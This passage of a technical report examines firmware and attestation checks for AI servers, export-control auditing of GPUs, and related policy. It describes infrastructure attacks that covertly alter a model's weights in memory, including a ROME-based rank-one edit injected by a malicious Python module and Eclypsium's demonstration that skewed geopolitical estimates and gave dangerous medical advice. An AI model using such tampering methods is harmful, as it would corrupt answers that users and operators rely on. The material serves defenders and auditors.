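A server can run genuine firmware on every chip and still have a dangerous setting, such as the extra administrator account in the Cloudborne experiment. Makers rarely publish reference values for settings, so the operator needs its own baseline.

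Other chips may never appear in the evidence. In 2023 Zitai Chen and David Oswald described PMFault, an attack on certain Supermicro server boards through the chip that regulates the main processor's voltage. An attacker who controlled the BMC, or had full privileges on the host, could command this chip to lower the voltage enough to cause errors in protected computations, or raise it enough to permanently damage the processor. The attack needs no change to the processor's firmware or the host's boot firmware. Buyers should ask for a list of every programmable chip on a board, including those the maker does not measure, and find out which software can send them commands.

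#### Added hardware

An attacker with physical access can add a device that reports nothing. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack in which someone who controls a server uses a device on its memory connections to replay old encrypted data, which the processor accepts. TEE.fail used a similar device to recover signing keys.

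Encryption alone doesn't stop an attacker from putting old data back into memory. The processor can still decrypt a valid encrypted value that the memory held earlier, and without a separate record of the latest version it cannot detect that the value is old. For instance, an attacker might restore an earlier setting after a program had changed it. The firmware and its measurements would not change.

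Processor makers could add protection against replay, but the extra records take up memory and slow access to it. For existing machines, the main defence is physical security, as it is against TEE.fail.

Makers sometimes give up protection on internal links for speed. In NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode, for HGX servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, attestation covers the configuration of the four switches as well as the GPUs. However, NVIDIA leaves the NVLink connections between the GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. Someone who tapped those connections could read the traffic while every measurement still matched, although tapping such fast links would be difficult.

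#### Host software

An attacker who can run code alongside the model may not need special hardware or firmware. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) demonstrated this with a malicious module written in Python, the programming language most AI software uses. The module rewrote a model's weights in GPU memory to corrupt its answers.

They used a published technique called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which researchers developed to change individual facts that a language model has learned. It adds a small correction to one of the model's tables of weights:

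```
W′ = W + u vᵀ
```

W is the original table, and u and v are two lists of numbers chosen to change the answer about one subject. The edit can leave most other answers nearly the same, so it is much harder to notice than the damage from GPUHammer.

A GPU firmware check would pass because the module used the GPU normally. Stojaczyk and Tinoco's company, Stealthium, sells a monitoring tool that traces each program on the GPU back to the Python code that launched it. The company therefore benefits from showing that other tools miss the attack, but the gap is real. Customers can also include the AI software in their virtual machine's measurements, so that adding a module changes a hash. This works only if the software cannot load unmeasured modules later.

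### The October 2026 demonstration

On 29 October 2026 Eclypsium published *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, a report on changing a model's behaviour by compromising the equipment it runs on. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) says the company partnered with NVIDIA on the demonstration, which used an NVIDIA platform.

The researchers altered the model's weights remotely. In one test, they raised its estimate of how likely China was to invade Taiwan. In another, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. The attack could take less than a minute, and the user would see no sign of it, according to 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, a Taiwanese news report.

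*AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) describes an attack that requires access to the server's DPU or BMC and works only if certain protections are off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the server's memory. The attack therefore compromised the infrastructure around the model, and the changes that affected the model's answers were in memory.

International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a privileged component can alter a model "after the normal verification steps have completed". An operator could verify the model's file before loading it and still get answers from different weights, because the weights could change between the time of check and the time of use.

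#### Would a firmware check have caught it?

A firmware check would not have detected the altered weights, because weights are not firmware. It might have detected the attacker's foothold on the DPU or BMC, depending on how the attacker got in. The published descriptions of the demonstration do not establish whether anyone replaced firmware on either device. These are the main possibilities:

| How the attacker controls the DPU or BMC | Would a firmware hash check catch it? |
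|---|---|
| With a stolen password or an extra account | No, because the firmware is unchanged |
| By exploiting a flaw without changing the stored image | Not from measurements taken at start-up |
| With malware in the DPU's operating system | Not on a BlueField-3, whose listed measurements omit that system |
| With a replacement firmware image | Yes, if an uncompromised component measures it after the change |

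An operator might also notice that someone had switched off a protection, but only if the device reports that setting and the operator knows the correct value.

#### How serious the threat is

Eclypsium sells firmware checks, so it has an interest in showing that infrastructure is dangerous. NVIDIA's participation makes the result more credible, and two independent hardware security specialists who reviewed the findings at CNN's request also considered them credible. The attack would still be difficult in a well-run data centre because of the access it requires. It is much more plausible where operators have left management controllers exposed or protections turned off.

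According to 何, NVIDIA responded that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. That answer is reasonable for a server with those protections correctly configured, but it means the security of the model can depend on a setting, which the operator has to verify along with the firmware.

Attackers may not need the DPU or BMC either. Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. Geller also quotes an example from Eclypsium's report in which a subtle change makes a coding model choose unsafe components or weaken security checks. The damage could spread to every program the model helps to write.

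Confidential computing addresses much of this risk. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes keeping models and data encrypted throughout their use, which should prevent a compromised DPU from making useful changes to the protected memory. The customer still has to keep malicious software out of the virtual machine, where the model is readable, and an attacker with physical access can weaken the protection with attacks such as DDRop.

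Operators can also send the model test questions at random times and compare the answers with earlier ones. This would quickly reveal the collapse in accuracy that GPUHammer caused. It would probably miss an edit that affected only questions about Taiwan, unless the test included one. Hashing the weights in memory is therefore more reliable.

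## Who uses these checks, when, and under what rules?

Operators use firmware checks to decide whether a server may join their data centre, receive a valuable model or pass to another customer. An outsider, such as a government enforcing export rules, can also use these checks to audit the operator. This is harder because the operator controls most of the equipment that produces the results.

### A server's working life

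| Stage | What the operator checks | What a pass permits |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Every component's firmware, and each device's identity against the order | Payment, and connection to the data centre's network |
| Start of a training run | Fresh evidence from every server in the job | Release of the keys to the model and data |
| Change of tenant | Firmware after a restart, plus the BMC's accounts and settings | Assignment to the next customer |
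| Routine monitoring | New evidence, and newly announced flaws in installed releases | Continued use |
| Disposal | Reinstalled firmware, and removal of data and credentials | Sale or reuse elsewhere |

Delivery is the best time to record each device's identity certificate and the values that makers don't publish, such as a network card's fuse settings. The operator should do this on an isolated network, because a compromised BMC could attack other machines as soon as someone connects it. Replacement parts need the same treatment, since a repair can bring in a GPU with an old firmware release or an unknown history.

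Ordinary acceptance tests don't replace the firmware check. NVIDIA (2026) publishes requirements for the cloud companies that supply it with GPU capacity. Each block of servers, typically containing 512 GPUs, must perform within 5 per cent of NVIDIA's target on a set of benchmarks. These benchmarks would expose a faulty or badly configured block, but firmware that secretly copied data might not slow the GPUs enough to fail them. Where NVIDIA has no clear test for a requirement, the supplier grades itself and NVIDIA reviews the result. A buyer who receives such a report should ask which answers came from tests and which from self-grading.

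At the start of a training run, the difficulty is the number of servers. Suppose a run needs 2,000 servers, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing its check for an innocent reason. The chance that they all pass is:

```
0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 13.5%
```

Keeping checked spares and giving the keys only to servers that pass is more practical than requiring every server originally chosen for a run to pass, which would usually delay the run. Long runs also stop and resume after hardware faults, and the operator can use these interruptions to restart and recheck the machines.

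Between tenants, the provider should assume that the last customer tampered with the server. The first design principle of NVIDIA's NICo, which manages bare-metal servers, is "The machine is untrustworthy", and NVIDIA requires all monitoring to be out of band, meaning by a route that doesn't depend on the server's own operating system. Wiping the customer's data is a separate job. NVIDIA's requirements for cloud suppliers define data sanitisation as making tenant data infeasible to recover, which a provider could do while leaving altered firmware in place. The Cloudborne researchers found such a gap at IBM.

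At disposal, the seller should reinstall the maker's firmware, check it, and delete stored passwords and network settings. A matching firmware hash doesn't confirm that the data has been deleted. The seller should also remove the device's certificate from the seller's list of accepted hardware, so that the next owner can't use the old GPU to pass a check at the seller's site. If the seller destroys the GPU, a record of its identity is still useful because it may help someone notice if a supposedly destroyed GPU starts responding to requests.

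### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence automates routine monitoring. It became generally available in 2026, and NVIDIA offers it free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs. Most of the service concerns ordinary maintenance, such as finding overheated or idle GPUs, but it also includes a firmware check:

1. The operator installs a program called an agent on each server.
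2. The agent asks the GPU for its measurements, which the GPU signs.
3. The agent sends this evidence to NVIDIA's remote attestation service, which compares it with the manifests.
4. The attestation service returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence, which shows it on the operator's dashboard.

The check runs daily or whenever the operator asks for it. Checking 100,000 GPUs daily takes an average of only 1.2 requests per second. The operator still has to restart servers from time to time, because the firmware hashes may date from the GPU's last start.

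NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence Agent* is open source, so operators can read its code to see what it collects. NVIDIA says the agent cannot change the host's configuration. The agent's code does not let operators inspect the service that produces the verdict.

Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but it attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* describes this as a limit on how the Fleet Intelligence agent uses attestation. Hopper GPUs can still sign measurements, so the owner of an H100 can send evidence directly to the attestation service. An operator with a mixed fleet should record which GPUs have passed a firmware check and which have only been reported healthy.

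The service also lists known vulnerabilities, each with the number of affected machines and the version that fixes it. NVIDIA compiles this list by checking its security bulletins against the driver and VBIOS versions that machines report. That is a good way to find missed updates, although malware that fakes a version number could keep a machine off the list.

### Offline sites and NVIDIA's data collection

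A site with no outside connection can't send daily evidence to NVIDIA, but it can use Trust Outpost, an on-premises system that stores copies of NVIDIA's manifests and revocation data. NVIDIA also recommends Trust Outpost for organisations whose data must stay within a particular country.

Under terms that NVIDIA (2026) last modified in September, a cloud company that stores NVIDIA's results and passes them to customers must also publish how often it refreshes its copies and warn that NVIDIA may update the originals more often. It must not alter any result that it presents as NVIDIA's, and it must tell customers promptly about revocations. A customer can use the published refresh interval to judge how long a GPU might keep passing after NVIDIA revokes its manifest.

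Under the same terms, the cloud provider may not stop its customers from using NVIDIA's services directly. A customer who suspects the provider can therefore get a verdict without relying on the provider's copy. The attestation tools are free for development use, but a company that builds them into a commercial product needs a paid licence.

NVIDIA collects names, email addresses and technical records from its software to provide the attestation services, in addition to the IP addresses and GPU identifiers mentioned in its notices. It promises to delete data that it no longer needs for the service, security or troubleshooting, but gives no fixed date.

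Fleet Intelligence gathers more, because it is also a monitoring service. It shows each machine's utilisation, temperature and power consumption over time and keeps the data for 365 days by default, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. NVIDIA says the agent collects only machine data, not the contents of customers' work. Even so, a year of utilisation figures could reveal when a company ran a large training job and roughly how many GPUs it used.

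### The requirement for cloud companies outside the United States

When NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence in 2025, it described the software as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" and presented it mainly as a way to keep GPUs running efficiently. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would make Fleet Intelligence mandatory for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs.

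The stated purpose is to combat smuggling, and the announcement doesn't give firmware integrity as a reason. NVIDIA describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool customers can use to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. A provider could therefore meet that purpose with Hopper GPUs, even though Fleet Intelligence can't attest their firmware.

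NVIDIA, not a law, imposes this requirement. It accompanies new US rules on remote access to AI chips, which NVIDIA says it is applying worldwide. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that these rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. NVIDIA had already taken a smaller step, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, by requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

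Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that Bloomberg sees the overhaul as a shift from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls. NVIDIA announced it the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress about advanced chips reaching China. The timing suggests political pressure played a part, but has no bearing on whether the tool works.

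Some sellers would accept the extra work. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a US server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He also said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval.

### When the operator is the party being checked

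An operator checking its own servers wants an accurate result, but one that has secretly moved GPUs to a country where they are prohibited wants a false result, and could use its control of the host, the network and the building to try to produce one.

The Fleet Intelligence agent runs on that host. NVIDIA's *Architecture* shows that its readings pass from the GPU through NVIDIA's driver and other monitoring software before reaching the agent. A dishonest operator could modify any of these programs, or write a fake agent based on the published code. The operator could also limit what the agent reports without modifying anything, because NVIDIA lets operators choose which components the agent monitors and how often it collects data. Those options are harmless in a maintenance tool, but an auditor would need to fix the settings in advance and treat missing data as a failure.

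An auditor can trust signed measurements more than a host name, a utilisation figure or a location label that arrives through the agent, because the GPU's signature is harder for the operator to forge.

#### What NVIDIA's signature on a report proves

NVIDIA offers inventory reports for auditors, which it signs so that anyone can detect later changes. The auditor receives a spreadsheet file and a separate signature, and checks them with a free program called cosign. If the check succeeds, the auditor knows that Fleet Intelligence produced that exact file. But a validly signed report could still contain a false entry if an operator's modified agent sent one and the service accepted it.

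NVIDIA doesn't record these signatures in a public log. It says verification remains sound without one, which is correct for detecting an altered file. But a log would also help outsiders discover whether NVIDIA had signed two different reports about the same fleet.

Auditors also need to keep track of NVIDIA's signing key. If a key is compromised, NVIDIA replaces it and asks customers to download their reports again with new signatures. NVIDIA provides only the latest key, so a genuine old report may fail the signature check. An auditor who keeps using a compromised key might accept a report forged with it.

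#### Location and the speed of light

A matching firmware hash does not show where a GPU is. A smuggled H100 with genuine firmware produces the same measurements in any country. A dishonest operator could leave a server at the approved address and relay each request to the GPU abroad, and the identity and firmware checks would still pass.

Timing can limit this kind of relay. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, citing Reuters, describes software that approximates a GPU's location from the time it takes to communicate with NVIDIA's servers. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If t is the time between the request and the reply, the greatest possible distance d is:

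```
d ≤ 300 km/ms × t / 2
```

If a GPU replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. The operator can delay the reply to make the GPU seem farther away, but can't make the signal arrive sooner.

The GPU itself must sign the reply, or a nearby computer could answer in its place. Signing also takes time. If it took 100 milliseconds, the total would be 110 milliseconds and the limit would grow to 16,500 kilometres, which covers most of the Earth. The auditor can subtract the minimum time that signing takes, but every millisecond of uncertainty adds 150 kilometres to the limit. The method is better at showing that a GPU is in roughly the right region than at confirming its exact address.

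#### Visits to the building

The owner of the building can also attack the hardware. TEE.fail demonstrates such an attack, and a large operator with something to hide could afford much better equipment than the paper describes. Site visits are therefore needed to support remote evidence, and NVIDIA says it will continue to inspect customers' sites after shipment.

Inspectors don't have to examine every GPU. Suppose an operator bought 10,000 and has moved 100 of them elsewhere. An inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random from the sales records and asks to see those GPUs. The chance that at least one is missing is approximately:

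```
1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%
```

The inspector must choose which GPUs to check from NVIDIA's sales records, because a dishonest operator would leave missing GPUs off its own list. The operator also must not have time to bring the missing GPUs back or borrow substitutes. During the visit, the inspector can connect trusted equipment to each selected GPU and have it sign a nonce, which is stronger evidence of its identity than a serial number on a label.

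### Export control and AI agreements

One reason to use these checks in export control is the scale of the smuggling. In a letter with a reply date of 18 June 2026, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), a senator asked whether NVIDIA's audit committee considered the unlawful diversion of products "totaling billions of dollars" a material risk. The letter cites news reports that prosecutors had charged a co-founder of server maker Supermicro with smuggling. Paper records can't show where a GPU went after its first delivery, but a signed reply to one of these checks at least shows that the GPU still exists and that someone at the registered customer can reach it.

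Firmware checks play a supporting role in export control, because officials mainly want to know which GPU is responding and where it is. If GPUs relied on replaceable firmware to report their location or enforce a limit on their use, an operator could try to install a version that reported a false location or ignored the limit. Comparing a measurement of the firmware with reference values could reveal that version, provided the operator couldn't also corrupt the measurement.

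This role would be larger in an agreement between countries or companies to limit the training of powerful AI models. Yonadav Shavit proposed such a scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Firmware on AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights of the model being trained. The developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors could later test whether those records explained the snapshots. The scheme would also track the supply of chips, so that nobody could train a large model on hidden ones.

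The snapshots are worthless if a developer can install firmware that skips them or saves false ones, so inspectors would have to confirm that each chip runs the agreed firmware. Comparing hashes is a natural way to do this, because a hash identifies the firmware without revealing anything about the model.

#### Privacy

Fleet Intelligence reveals more than an export audit needs. An auditor confirming a GPU's identity and location has no obvious use for a year of power and utilisation data, and a cloud company may reasonably worry about sharing that data with a supplier that also deals with its competitors. NVIDIA lets operators write sample output to a local file and read it before sending anything, but this doesn't reduce what a mandatory programme may require them to send. A narrower tool could send only the GPU's signed identity, its firmware measurements and a timed reply.

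#### Dependence on one maker

An export audit makes the customer even more dependent on NVIDIA, because NVIDIA also signs the report for the auditor. NVIDIA earns money from every GPU it sells, so a government might hesitate to rely on its verdict alone.

This is a serious obstacle to an international agreement. A country that doesn't trust the United States is unlikely to accept an American company to judge its compliance, and the United States would have the same objection to a Chinese chipmaker. Firmware that both sides could read and rebuild from source would help, because each could calculate the expected hash for itself. They would still need a way to establish that the chips' measurements of that firmware were genuine.

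If operators withhold work from every GPU that fails the check, a mistaken revocation or a long outage at NVIDIA could idle healthy machines in many data centres at once. Contracts should specify what happens in that case.

#### Evasion

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described the location feature as a possible deterrent to smuggling, but the software was then optional, and smugglers will not volunteer to install a tracking tool. The new requirement reduces this weakness for neoclouds, but it doesn't affect a company that buys GPUs under a false name and never connects them to NVIDIA's service.

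The most useful signal may therefore be a GPU's failure to respond. If NVIDIA's sales records list 10,000 GPUs at a company and only 9,900 respond, the auditor has 100 serial numbers to ask about. Some will be broken or in storage, and the operator should be able to produce them. This method depends on accurate records of resales and repairs, and it works equally well for GPUs whose firmware nobody can check.

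### US law and NIST guidance

Companies that sell firmware security products often cite official documents to support their products. These documents can stress the importance of firmware security without requiring anyone to compare firmware with a database of known-good hashes.

| Document | Does it require a comparison with reference hashes? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 | No | Orders a security framework for the Defense Department's AI |
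| NIST SP 800-193 (2018) | No, but it recommends checking firmware with a signature or a hash | Gives guidelines for protecting, checking and restoring firmware |
| NIST SP 800-223 (2024) | No | Gives voluntary guidance on securing high-performance computers |
| NIST SP 1800-34 (2022) | No, but it demonstrates comparison with declared measurements | Shows how an organisation can verify computers it buys and uses |

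Section 1513 directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of physical and cyber security standards for AI that the department acquires. The framework has to address supply-chain risks and tampering, and firmware checks would fit under either. But the section leaves the choice of technical measures to the department, so a supplier would have to compare firmware against known-good images only if the framework or a contract required it.

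SP 800-193 is the most relevant of the four because it covers firmware throughout a computer, including BMCs, network cards and GPUs. NIST recommends that a device verify its firmware before running it, using a digital signature or a cryptographic hash. A device can do this without a reference database by checking its maker's signature on the firmware at every start. The guidelines therefore support firmware verification, but they do not show that every operator needs a commercial collection of hashes.

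In SP 1800-34, Boyens and colleagues demonstrate how customers can verify computers on delivery and during use. Because the demonstration compares components with attributes and measurements that the manufacturer or buyer has declared, it is good evidence that such checks are workable. Organisations can copy the example but are not required to.

Vendors also cite the executive order of 2 June 2026 and NSPM-11, a national security presidential memorandum. When a vendor cites these or any other official text, a buyer should ask for the exact clause, whom it binds, and whether it specifies a comparison with reference values. A general requirement for "firmware integrity" or "supply-chain security" may let an operator choose signature checks, its own baseline or the maker's manifests.
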